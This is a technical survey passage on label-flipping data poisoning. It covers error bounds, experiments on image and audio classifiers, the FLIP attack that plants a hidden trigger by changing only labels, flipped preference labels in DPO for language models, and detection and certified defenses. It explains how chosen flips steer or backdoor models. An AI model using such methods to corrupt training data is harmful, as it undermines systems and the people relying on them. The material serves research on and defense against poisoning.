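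Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, closed the remaining gap between ε and 2ε. A learner that must always give the same answer to the same input can't guarantee an error below 2ε in general. The hard case is a region $R$ consisting of a single common input, because a fixed answer is either right or wrong on all of it. Blanc gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to ε by randomizing its answers. When no single input is common, a classifier with fixed answers can do about as well by making a separate random choice for each input.

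An interpolating network that repeats wrong labels exactly as often as they occur in training has an error of ε. This is a poor result under uniform noise, where predicting the majority label would remove the errors, but it is the best worst-case guarantee available against an attacker who concentrates the flips.

### Attackers who can also change the inputs

Much of the theory gives the attacker control over inputs as well as labels. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study malicious noise, in which each example has a probability ε of coming from the attacker, who may supply any input with any label. They prove that to guarantee an error below γ, any learner needs

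$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

regardless of its computing power or the number of examples. For 90% accuracy, the attacker must control less than about 9.1% of the data. Their proof uses the same idea as the coin tosses. They construct two learning problems with different correct answers, and an attacker for each, so that the learner receives identical data in both.

Under malicious noise, the attacker can't choose which examples to replace. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed that restriction in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, where the attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. The table compares the lowest error a learner with unlimited data can guarantee against each kind of noise, using Blanc's results for the three kinds of attacker.

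| Source of the errors | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at the same rate for every input, below one half | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker controls a random share ε of examples, inputs and labels | ε/(1 − ε) | half of ε/(1 − ε) |
| Attacker chooses a share ε of examples and changes only labels | 2ε | ε |
| Attacker chooses a share ε of examples and changes inputs and labels | 2ε | 1.5ε |

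Against a learner whose predictions are deterministic, an attacker gains more from choosing which examples to corrupt than from being able to rewrite them. An attacker who chooses the examples can force as much error by changing only their labels as by changing their inputs too. When the corrupted share ε is small, an attacker given randomly selected examples can force only about half as much error, even with full control over their inputs and labels.

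Seeing the dataset first matters less. The coin-toss attacker needs to know only a suitable region, not the individual training examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent result that attackers who see the data before acting are, in general, no harder to handle than attackers who must commit to their changes in advance. For attackers who change only labels, this equivalence requires the learner to use some additional data and computing time.

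The limits in the table concern average error, which can hide a severe failure in one class. With a flip budget ε of 3%, a learner with fixed answers can keep its error near 6%, but on CIFAR-10 it could still get 60% of one class wrong if all its errors fell in that class. The guarantees also don't cover a deep network that can fit any labeling of its training set, so chosen flips may push such a network's error above 2ε.

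## What have attackers who choose the labels achieved against deep networks?

Attackers who choose which labels to flip have planted backdoors in deep networks far more reliably than they have lowered overall accuracy. Flipping 3% of CIFAR-10's labels can make a network misclassify nearly every image that carries the attacker's trigger. Flipping about the same share of labels by a simple class rule lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points. Few experiments also flip the same number of labels at random for comparison, so it is often unclear how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices.

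### Overall accuracy is hard to lower

A few chosen flips can badly damage a support vector machine, as in the toy problem with 100 training points. Deep networks have held up much better. Paleka and Sanyal write that the test error of deep networks is "surprisingly difficult to hurt" by flipping a small fraction of labels. They also cite a finding that, on some datasets, adversarial poisoning lowers accuracy about as much as uniform label noise.

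They attribute this finding to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), but its main experiments make a slightly different comparison. Lu and colleagues added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set, kept the clean examples, and trained each model from scratch. In one condition, the added images had flipped labels. The flips followed a fixed rule instead of chance. On MNIST, a digit $y$ got the label $10-y$, so a 3 became a 7. Taken literally, the rule leaves every 5 correct and gives every 0 a label that doesn't exist. In another condition, the labels stayed correct, and a second network altered the images to raise the victim's loss after retraining.

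| Dataset and model | Clean test accuracy | Points lost to flipped labels | Points lost to altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Flipping labels reduced the number of correctly classified test images, out of 10,000, by five on one MNIST network and by one on the other. Altering images lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 35 times as many points as flipping labels did, so the attack that did real damage wasn't a label-flipping attack. The table doesn't show that choosing labels is useless, because nobody optimized these flips. It also doesn't include random flips for comparison.

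In a more extreme test, Lu and colleagues added as many flipped examples as there were clean ones. The two MNIST networks lost 0.1 and 0.07 points, which they take as further evidence of the tolerance that Rolnick and colleagues had found. The class rule can't easily explain this result. Under that rule, images of a 3 would have equally many labels "3" and "7", which is the tipping point for errors that all go to one class, and even an ideal classifier would get about half of them wrong. The small loss makes more sense if the flips were spread over many classes, in which case the test was close to uniform noise and is weak evidence of what an attacker could do.

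Larger training sets were also harder to poison. Lu and colleagues found this when they ran two older attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s, always poisoning 3% of the data. Some of the early attack experiments had used training sets of only 100 to 1,000 examples.

### Why a small share of poisoned data may not be enough

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) offers an explanation. Training can only settle on weights at which the average gradient over the training data is zero. If an attacker wants the model to end up with harmful weights $w$, the clean examples' gradients at $w$ would usually move it toward better weights, so the poisoned examples' gradients have to cancel them.

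In logistic regression there is a limit to how hard one example can push. Let $t$ be the model's score for an example, $\langle w,x\rangle$, multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). The product of $w$ with that example's gradient is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

which never falls below about −0.28. If the same product, averaged over the clean examples, is a positive number $G$, then the number of poisoned examples must be at least

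$$\frac{G}{0.28}$$

times the number of clean ones. With $G=0.05$, the attacker has to add at least 18% as many examples as the dataset already has. With fewer, no combination of images and labels can produce those weights. An attacker limited to flipped labels on real images faces at least the same threshold.

The limit applies to one particular set of weights, and other harmful weights may have a lower limit. The calculation also assumes that the attacker adds examples. It doesn't account for the correct examples that are lost when an attacker changes existing labels instead.

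Harmful weights exist close to good ones. On MNIST, poisoning 3% of the data changed a convolutional network's weights by a relative amount of 0.74 and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Changing the weights directly by only 0.5 lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. The network was fragile, but training on the poisoned data didn't reach those harmful weights.

### Choosing new flips at every step

An attacker with access to the training process can do more. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers distributed training, in which many participants contribute labeled examples and a server averages the gradients. The attacker controls some of the examples and can flip a limited share of their labels. In each round, it chooses the flips that make the average gradient agree least with the clean one.

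For logistic regression with several classes, this choice has an exact solution. An example with input $x$ contributes $(p_j-y_j)\,x$ to the gradient for class $j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 otherwise. Changing the label from cat to dog therefore adds $x$ to the gradient for "cat" and subtracts it from the gradient for "dog", whatever the model predicts. The effects of separate flips add up, so the most harmful set consists of the flips that are most harmful individually. The proof covers a single training step and doesn't show that a series of such steps produces the worst final model.

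El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared chosen label flips with the same number of random flips, training logistic regression and a two-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, six times each. The chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more, and caused substantial damage or unstable training when only 5% of the labels in a round were wrong. Replacing the average with a median, or discarding the most extreme values, didn't stop the attack on the two-layer network. In those tests, the attack was nearly as effective as an established one that sends the server false gradients.

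For the same number of flips, the attacker usually did more damage when choosing from a larger pool of examples, probably because a larger pool contains more of the labels that do the most harm when flipped.

These results depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who sees all the model's weights in every round and picks new flips each time. A budget of 5% per round also allows more than changing 5% of a stored dataset. The attacker controls a different random part of the data each time, so over 200 epochs far more than 5% of the images can have a wrong label at some point. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect the attack to work less well if the attacker must use a substitute model. Neither of their models is a deep convolutional network of the kind that Lu and colleagues found so hard to hurt.

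Flipping chosen labels can also reduce the accuracy of a pretrained language model. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell positive from negative film reviews. They flipped the labels of the most influential training reviews, and accuracy fell further as they flipped more. Their main comparison is with defended models, so it doesn't separate the effect of choosing which labels to flip from the effect of having more wrong labels.

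### A small class: trucks classified as cars

Making a network misclassify one small class should take far fewer flips than lowering its overall accuracy. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this on sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 clips in six classes. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips, while only about 260 clips are of trucks, with about 182 of those in the training set. Dahme relabeled randomly selected training trucks as cars, trained a small convolutional network three times at each flip rate, and counted how many trucks in the test set it classified as cars.

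| Truck labels flipped | Share of training trucks | Overall test accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | About 0% |
| 48 | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | More than 100% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme describes the 48 flips as 0.5% of the dataset, but they changed about one in four truck labels. The other 134 training trucks kept the correct label, so "truck" was still the most common label for clips that are clearly trucks.

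Flipping a minority of a class's labels can be enough to change predictions on ambiguous clips. Suppose a recording comes from a truck with probability $p$ and otherwise from a car. If an attacker changes 26% of truck labels to "car", the recording is labelled "truck" with probability $0.74\,p$. The Bayes classifier then predicts "car" whenever $p$ is below 0.68, instead of below 0.5, so it misclassifies trucks whose $p$ lies between these values. The data contain about 31 cars for every truck, which makes ambiguity more likely because a sound that either could have made usually comes from a car.

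However, this would explain the result only if almost every test truck fell in the narrow range between 0.5 and 0.68. A network that fits its wrong labels may also repeat them on new inputs, but if it did so as often as they occurred in training, it would mislabel about a quarter of trucks, not 95.7%.

The table gives two reasons to doubt these results. Its last row lists more flips than there were training trucks. If all the truck labels had been flipped, the network would have had no examples of the class, yet the failure rate was the same as with 48 flips. Overall accuracy is also surprisingly steady. Trucks make up 2.7% of the clips, so going from recognizing all of them to calling 95.7% of them cars should lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but it didn't change with 48 flips.

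One possible explanation is that the network trained on clean labels was already getting most trucks wrong. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84.4%, so the network could reach 87.6% accuracy without recognizing many trucks. If it was already calling them cars before the labels were flipped, the headline figure greatly overstates the effect of the flips. Dahme gives the clean rate only as approximately zero, without the confidence interval given for the other rates.

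Dahme did not run a control that flipped labels at random across the whole dataset. Forty-eight such flips would have changed the labels of only one or two training trucks, so the results would probably have been close to those of clean training. Repeated clean runs, with results for each class, would therefore be a more useful check. The failure rates are also coarse, since they are consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks.

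### Hidden triggers planted through labels alone

Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small patch as a trigger to the spectrograms of the relabeled recordings, the images of sound that the network takes as input. The network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the misclassification did not depend on the trigger.

FLIP, an attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh published in *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* (2023), plants a backdoor by changing only the training labels, so the trigger never appears in the images the victim trains on. The attacker first trains networks on a copy of the dataset containing the trigger, then searches for labels on the original images that would guide a new network's weights along a similar path. The attacker then flips the labels whose changes matter most.

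Dey and Islam made their 1,500 flips on CIFAR-10 to reproduce this attack. The trigger was a faint wave pattern that changed each pixel by at most 6 levels out of 255. With the trigger added, the network classified 99.7% of test trucks as deer, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on clean labels.

The flips were concentrated in one class, although the method does not require this. When the goal was to turn trucks into deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips fell on trucks. That was about 26% of the class, so most trucks kept the right label. The three-point loss in clean accuracy is about what one would expect if a network that fits every training label, including the 3% that are wrong, reproduced those errors at the same rate on new images.

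A different trigger worked much less often. When Dey and Islam put a small patch in one corner of the image, the attack succeeded on 32.4% of triggered images. The original paper reports 99.9%, but with patches in all four corners.

Dey and Islam's main control is a network trained on clean labels, not one trained with 1,500 random flips. Random flips carry no information about the trigger, so there is little reason to expect them to make the network respond to it. The missing control therefore matters less for this goal than for attacks on overall accuracy, which random flips also lower somewhat.

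### Do detectors of mislabeled data find the flips?

Some detectors find most of FLIP's changes, but only if they avoid the features of a network that has learned from the flipped labels. Dey and Islam showed this with a simple check that compares each image's label with the labels of its 20 most similar training images. They kept the check the same and changed only the network that measured similarity. For the attack that turns dogs into cats, the check ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than an unflipped one:

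- 55% of the time with the poisoned network's own features, barely better than chance
- 97% of the time with features from DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels
- 99.5% of the time with features from the same kind of network as the victim, trained on clean labels

The last condition isn't a usable defense, since a defender with clean labels has no need to look for wrong ones, but it shows that the problem comes from fitting the flipped labels. As the network learns to label certain dogs as cats, it moves their features closer to those of real cats, so the dogs no longer look out of place.

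The small-loss rule detected flipped labels somewhat better than the poisoned network's features did. It ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 76% of the time for dogs and 89% for trucks. But using it to catch 90% of the flips would mean deleting 29,393 correctly labeled images in the dog case and 14,382 in the truck case.

Finding flips is useful only if the retrained network is safer, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and trained again. They compared two ways of finding those images. SPECTRE, the defense recommended in the FLIP paper, looks for unusual patterns in the poisoned network's features. In their own method, they checked whether an image's DINOv2 features were closer to the average for another class than to the average for its own.

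| Attack and defense | Images deleted | Clean test accuracy | Triggered images sent to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer, no defense | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Trucks to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Trucks to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dogs to cats, no defense | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dogs to cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dogs to cats, class averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

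Similar classes are harder to protect. According to DINOv2's features, 265 dogs in the training set look enough like cats that the neighbor check would miss a changed label. No truck looks that much like a deer. Two other pairs, cars to trucks and cats to dogs, also had some such images, and there too the attack still worked on about a quarter of triggered images after deletion. (A clean network already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so not all the remaining errors come from the attack.)

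A better detection score didn't always lead to a safer network. Confident Learning, the method behind CleanLab, scored slightly higher than class averages at detecting flipped dog labels. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with class averages. The score measures the ranking of all 50,000 labels, while a defender deletes only the few thousand images ranked most suspicious.

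An attacker who knows which check the defender uses can avoid it. When Dey and Islam restricted the attacker to dog flips that the class-average check would consider normal, that check found only 1.4% of them, though the neighbor check still found 58.5%. The restricted attacks were also less effective. Even without any deletion, they succeeded on fewer than 30% of triggered dogs, compared with 94.67% for the unrestricted attack. An attacker who also redesigned the flips around the check might do better, but Dey and Islam didn't test this.

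The good results with DINOv2 may not carry over to other kinds of data. DINOv2 was trained on web images, many of which resemble those in CIFAR-10, and its features already separate CIFAR-10's ten classes well. They could be much worse at separating classes of medical scans or satellite images.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers often train language models on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to a prompt a person preferred, so flipping it marks the rejected answer as the preferred one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies these flips in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

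Their model is much simpler than a full language model. It describes each prompt and answer with 384 numbers taken from a text-processing network, and a weighted sum of these numbers determines how likely the answer is. Let $v_i$ be the preferred answer's numbers minus the rejected one's, let $\sigma_i$ be the model's current probability for the recorded preference, and let $\beta$ be a constant. The pair's gradient is

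$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma_i)\,v_i\quad\text{before the flip, and}\quad \beta\,\sigma_i\,v_i\quad\text{after it}.$$

The difference is always $\beta v_i$. As in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's case, the effect of a flip doesn't depend on the model's current weights, so an attacker can calculate it before training begins.

At the start of training, random flips on average shrink the gradient to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its clean size without changing its direction, as uniform noise does with two classes. An attacker can instead select pairs whose $v_i$ point in similar directions, and so steer the model in a different direction.

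Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (48,000 of 160,000). They chose the flips at random, by the size of each flip's effect, or to move the model toward the attacker's preferred behavior. They measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

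Flipping the pairs with the largest effect produced a divergence of 0.155. Removing the 48,000 highest-impact pairs before training reduced it to 0.018. The defense works well here because it removes exactly the pairs that the attack flipped. Swapping two answers doesn't change the size of their difference, so the defender gets the same ranking from flipped data as from clean data. Removing those pairs helped much less against the attack aimed at a particular behavior, lowering the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 in models that also had a penalty for moving far from their starting point.

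Yang and colleagues ran the random control at the same budget, but their headline comparisons are between defenses against a given attack, not between random and chosen flips. A divergence also shows only that the probabilities of the model's answers changed, not whether the answers became worse or more harmful. Yang and colleagues call the 30% budget a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. In further tests on three preference datasets, their defenses with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped. At smaller budgets, the distortion from the defenses could be larger than the damage from the flips.

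## What does tolerance of random noise tell a defender about chosen flips?

A defender can learn little about chosen flips from a network's tolerance of random noise. A network that stays accurate with 80% random errors may still be vulnerable to an attacker who changes 5% of the labels. Nor does a network's ability to fit random labels mean it is easy to attack. A defender who wants assurance needs a certificate, which covers every choice of flips up to a stated number. On CIFAR-10, the best-known certificates protect half of the test images against a few hundred flips, less than 1% of the labels.

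### Fitting wrong labels and being misled by them

A model's ability to fit wrong labels doesn't determine how much those labels harm its predictions on new inputs. In the linear example of benign overfitting, three classifiers reproduced the same wrong labels, yet their test errors ranged from 25% to practically zero. The random-label experiment alone therefore doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' inference that deep networks are highly susceptible to label flipping.

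An inability to memorize doesn't protect a classifier either. The Bayes classifier doesn't memorize individual labels, but it misclassifies every new cat when most of the training cats are labeled as dogs.

A network that fits every training label will misclassify a flipped image whenever that same image comes up again, so one flip is enough to cause the error. This could matter for a spam filter that receives the same message many times.

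The survey's better evidence of danger comes from work on malware detection, in which an attacker used clustering to find influential examples. Flipping a small number of them did far more damage than random flips. This result concerns which labels the attacker flips rather than whether a network can fit them. Yet the survey's formula for flips with more than two classes draws the new label at random, which leaves out the attacker's choice of that label.

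### From 80% random noise to 5% chosen flips

Image networks can stay accurate on CIFAR-10 with about 80% uniform noise, or 40,000 wrong labels among 50,000. An attacker who can flip 5% of the labels changes at most 2,500. The attacker may still be the greater threat, because the number of wrong labels alone doesn't determine the danger.

A random-noise test averages over random error patterns, but an attacker needs only one harmful pattern. There are about $10^{6694}$ ways to give 2,500 of the 50,000 images a wrong label, and a test tries only a handful. In the subgroup of 200 black cats, for example, 101 flips to "dog" would make most of the labels wrong. Uniform noise at 5% gives the label "dog" to about one black cat on average. The probability that it does so to at least 101 is about $10^{-169}$, so no feasible number of random tests would reveal the problem.

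Both kinds of error can also act on the same prediction. Suppose a simple classifier uses 1,000 training images to classify a new picture as a cat or a dog. Each training image adds its weight to the score for the right answer if its label is correct, and subtracts it if the label is wrong. Twenty training images closely resemble the new picture and have a weight of 1 each, while the other 980 have a weight of 0.01.

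| Wrong labels | Score for the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | Correct |
| About 300, at random | 11.9 on average | Wrong about once in 280 draws |
| 15, all among the similar images | −0.2 | Always wrong |

The random errors are also mild because they are spread across many wrong labels. Among CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of cats, "cat" is still the most common label at 80% uniform noise, but flipping 2,501 of them to "dog" makes "dog" the most common.

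Early learning doesn't remove flipped labels that form a consistent pattern, because a network can learn a false pattern as early as a true one. Early stopping then preserves the false pattern, and the small-loss rule may accept the flipped labels as correct.

Overall accuracy can also hide an attack's effect. If the test set has the same proportion of black cats as the training set, 40 of its 10,000 images are black cats. Getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, while chance alone moves a score near 90% by about 0.3 points from one test set to another. Zhao and colleagues also list poisoning attacks that barely change a network's ordinary accuracy but widen the gap in errors between demographic groups or make the network easier to fool with altered inputs. Some of these attacks change inputs as well as labels.

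Random noise also doesn't depend on the defender's training method, whereas an attacker can adapt to it. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, tested such an attack on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. They trained only the top layer of a network. By choosing flips separately for each test image, they could change the prediction on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips per image, or 1.3% of the labels. They describe their attack as rudimentary, so a better one might need fewer flips.

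Defenders can train against chosen flips instead of random ones. Bal and colleagues do this with a support vector machine, which scores every training example by its influence on the class boundary. In each round, a simulated attacker flips some of the most influential labels and the machine adjusts to the result. The method kept higher accuracy than the alternatives as the attacker's budget grew, but it has no guarantee against other attacks.

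*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats uniform flips as the special case of an attacker with no strategy, and also considers flips that an attacker selects using a substitute model. It does not test an attacker who optimizes the flips through the defender's own training procedure.

### When tolerance of random noise does protect

Some attackers can do little more damage than random noise. Suppose someone can overwrite CIFAR-10's labels but can't see the images or the existing labels, and sets 2,500 of them to "dog". The new labels are all the same, but they are spread across all ten classes, so only about 250 of the 5,000 cats are relabeled "dog". For "dog" to outnumber "cat" among the cat images, the attacker would have to overwrite about half the dataset. A network that tolerates heavy uniform noise will probably tolerate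 2,500 blind changes.

An attacker who can flip only a few labels will also find it hard to lower overall accuracy. Against the Bayes classifier, each flip removes at most about two correct answers per 50,000 inputs, so 500 flips lower accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. This limit doesn't apply to interpolating networks, but Lu and colleagues' class-rule flips hardly lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy. This evidence is useful to a defender who cares only about average accuracy, but it doesn't cover attacks on one class, one subgroup or one input.

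### Turning random noise into a guarantee

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same under any choice of up to $r$ flips, so it needs no assumptions about what the attacker knows or wants. It also applies when the training data already contain up to $r$ flips, in which case training on the original labels would have given the same prediction.

A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is right, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certificate covering at least a given number of flips. A program that always answers "cat" is immune to any number of flips, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%.

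Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by deliberately adding random noise, a technique called randomized smoothing. In principle, the defender trains many classifiers on copies of the data, flips each label in each copy with probability $q$, and takes a majority vote. Let $p$ be the winner's share of the vote. If an attacker changes a few labels beforehand, the noisy copies still look much the same on average, so a large enough majority can't disappear. For two classes, the winner stays the same for any number of flips up to

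$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

In the example with 20 similar images, random noise at $q=0.3$ left the answer correct in 99.64% of draws. Putting $p=0.9964$ into the formula gives a guarantee against six chosen flips. Surviving about 300 random errors almost every time therefore certifies the majority vote against only six chosen ones. (Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter calculation that certifies roughly twice as many.)

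So tolerance of random noise can provide a guarantee, but even high tolerance covers only a few chosen flips. Certifying 100 flips at the same $q$ would require the losing answer to get fewer than one vote in $10^{30}$, and nobody could train enough networks to check that.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a bound on $p$ without training any noisy copies. A deep network can supply the features, as long as it learns them without the labels an attacker might have changed.

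On Dogfish, the smoothed classifier got 81.3% of test images right with a certificate that flipping up to 23 training labels would not change the prediction. Against the undefended network, 23 flips were enough to defeat it on almost every image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and, up to 427 flips, stayed above the 10% expected from guessing.

More smoothing noise makes each of the attacker's flips matter less, but it also shrinks the majority. On the harder datasets, smaller values of $q$ gave better certificates.

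### Splitting the labels and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit the effect of each flipped label. They divide the labeled examples into separate groups, train one classifier on each group, and let the classifiers vote. Each flip changes a label in only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture, with 141 votes for "cat", 100 for "dog" and 9 for other classes. "Cat" leads by 41. The most damaging thing a flip can do is to move a vote from "cat" to "dog", which shrinks the lead by two:

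| Flips | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 100 | Cat |
| 10 | 131 | 110 | Cat |
| 20 | 121 | 120 | Cat |
| 21 | 120 | 121 | Dog |

A lead of 41 votes therefore survives any 20 flips. In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The certificate is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

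The brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ equals 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the numbering and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier class.

The proof requires that a flip never moves an image to another group, so Levine and Feizi assign images to groups by sorting their pixel values and ignoring the labels. All the classifiers also share features that a network learned from the full set of images without labels, so each classifier can be trained with very few labels of its own. The table gives the results. Its last column is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

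| Dataset | Groups | Labels per group | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

With more groups, the attacker must change more votes, but each classifier learns from fewer labels. The certified number of flips can never exceed half the number of groups. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 1,000 raised the certified number from 25 to 392 and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

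These certificates hold only if the images are trustworthy. When Levine and Feizi let the attacker add or remove whole examples, they could no longer use the shared features, and the best certificate on CIFAR-10 fell to nine examples, with 70.16% accuracy.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the vote by splitting the data into smaller pieces and reusing each piece in several classifiers, which gives larger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least $n$ examples, the number of poisoned examples the best defense can tolerate in a dataset of $N$ is proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, voting among classifiers trained on about $n$ examples each is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided each classifier uses its data as efficiently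 as possible.

### Exact certificates

A vote certificate can greatly underestimate how many flips a prediction can withstand, because it is calculated as if a single flip could change any classifier's vote. An exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first exact certificate for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

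Their method relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity. The method writes the conditions for the machine's best solution as equations and represents each possible flip as a yes-or-no variable. A solver then does an exact search for the most harmful flips. The search can take exponentially long, so the method only works with up to a few hundred labeled examples.

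Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. On a two-class citation dataset with 20 labeled items, they compared an item-by-item certificate, which lets the attacker choose new flips for every test item, with a collective certificate, which makes the attacker choose one set of flips for the whole test set. With four flips, or 20% of the labels, the item-by-item certificate guaranteed none of the predictions, while the collective one guaranteed more than 40%. An attacker can usually poison a training set only once, so item-by-item results can greatly overstate how many predictions one attack can change.

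Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They showed that with strong enough regularization, the support vector machine gives every training label the same coefficient, whatever the labels are. With two classes, the prediction is then the sign of

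$$\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,Q_i,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 and $Q_i$ is the similarity between training image $i$ and the new image. The worst attack is easy to find: sort the labels by how much they support the current prediction, and flip them from the top until the flipped ones account for more than half of the total. The example with 20 similar images works this way. Half of its total score is 14.9, so 15 flips change the answer and the exact certificate is 14.

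This method gave a single wide network on CIFAR-10 nontrivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 classifiers can't certify anything beyond 500 flips.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use exact information about each classifier to improve the vote. With one kind of classifier on CIFAR-10, 10 groups gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. This challenges the idea that strong certificates require a large number of groups. But Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 flips with 1,000 groups and a different classifier, so the new result is an improvement for one type of classifier, not a record for the dataset. (The two papers also define the median slightly differently.)

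The certified networks are much simpler than the ones usually trained on CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take features that a deep network learned without labels and feed them into an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer. The labels therefore affect only a simple classifier on fixed features. With high probability, the predictions of a network of finite width $w$ differ from the infinite case by on the order of $\ln w/\sqrt w$, so the certificate is exact only at infinite width.

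Researchers are extending certificates to other settings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) provides label-flip certificates for large graphs. For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that defenders need to rule out specific harmful outputs as well as guarantee unchanged output. It certifies an AI agent's calls to external tools when 0.5% of the training data is poisoned, and covers models trained on human preferences.

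### Certified flips beside random noise

The table compares the random noise that Rolnick and colleagues' networks tolerated with the largest certificates in Levine and Feizi's main results.

| Dataset | Random labels wrong | Accuracy with random errors | Chosen flips certified for half of the test images | Accuracy of the certified classifier on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.1% | 91% | 645 (1.1% of labels) | 93.90% |
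| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85% | 392 (0.8% of labels) | 89.02% |

The percentages of random errors are roughly a hundred times as large as the certified percentages, but this ratio doesn't measure the attacker's advantage. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and added random ones, while each certified flip replaces a correct label. The certificates are also only lower bounds on the number of flips needed by an attacker who can choose new flips for every test image. The true number lies between the certificate and the smallest attack known to succeed on the same classifier.

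Certification also lowers accuracy. Lu and colleagues' undefended networks reached 99.13% on MNIST, about five points above the certified classifier, and 94.95% on CIFAR-10, about six points above. Part of the difference comes from the choice of network, so these gaps only roughly indicate the loss from certification. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured that loss more directly on telling 1s from 7s, where accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.5%.

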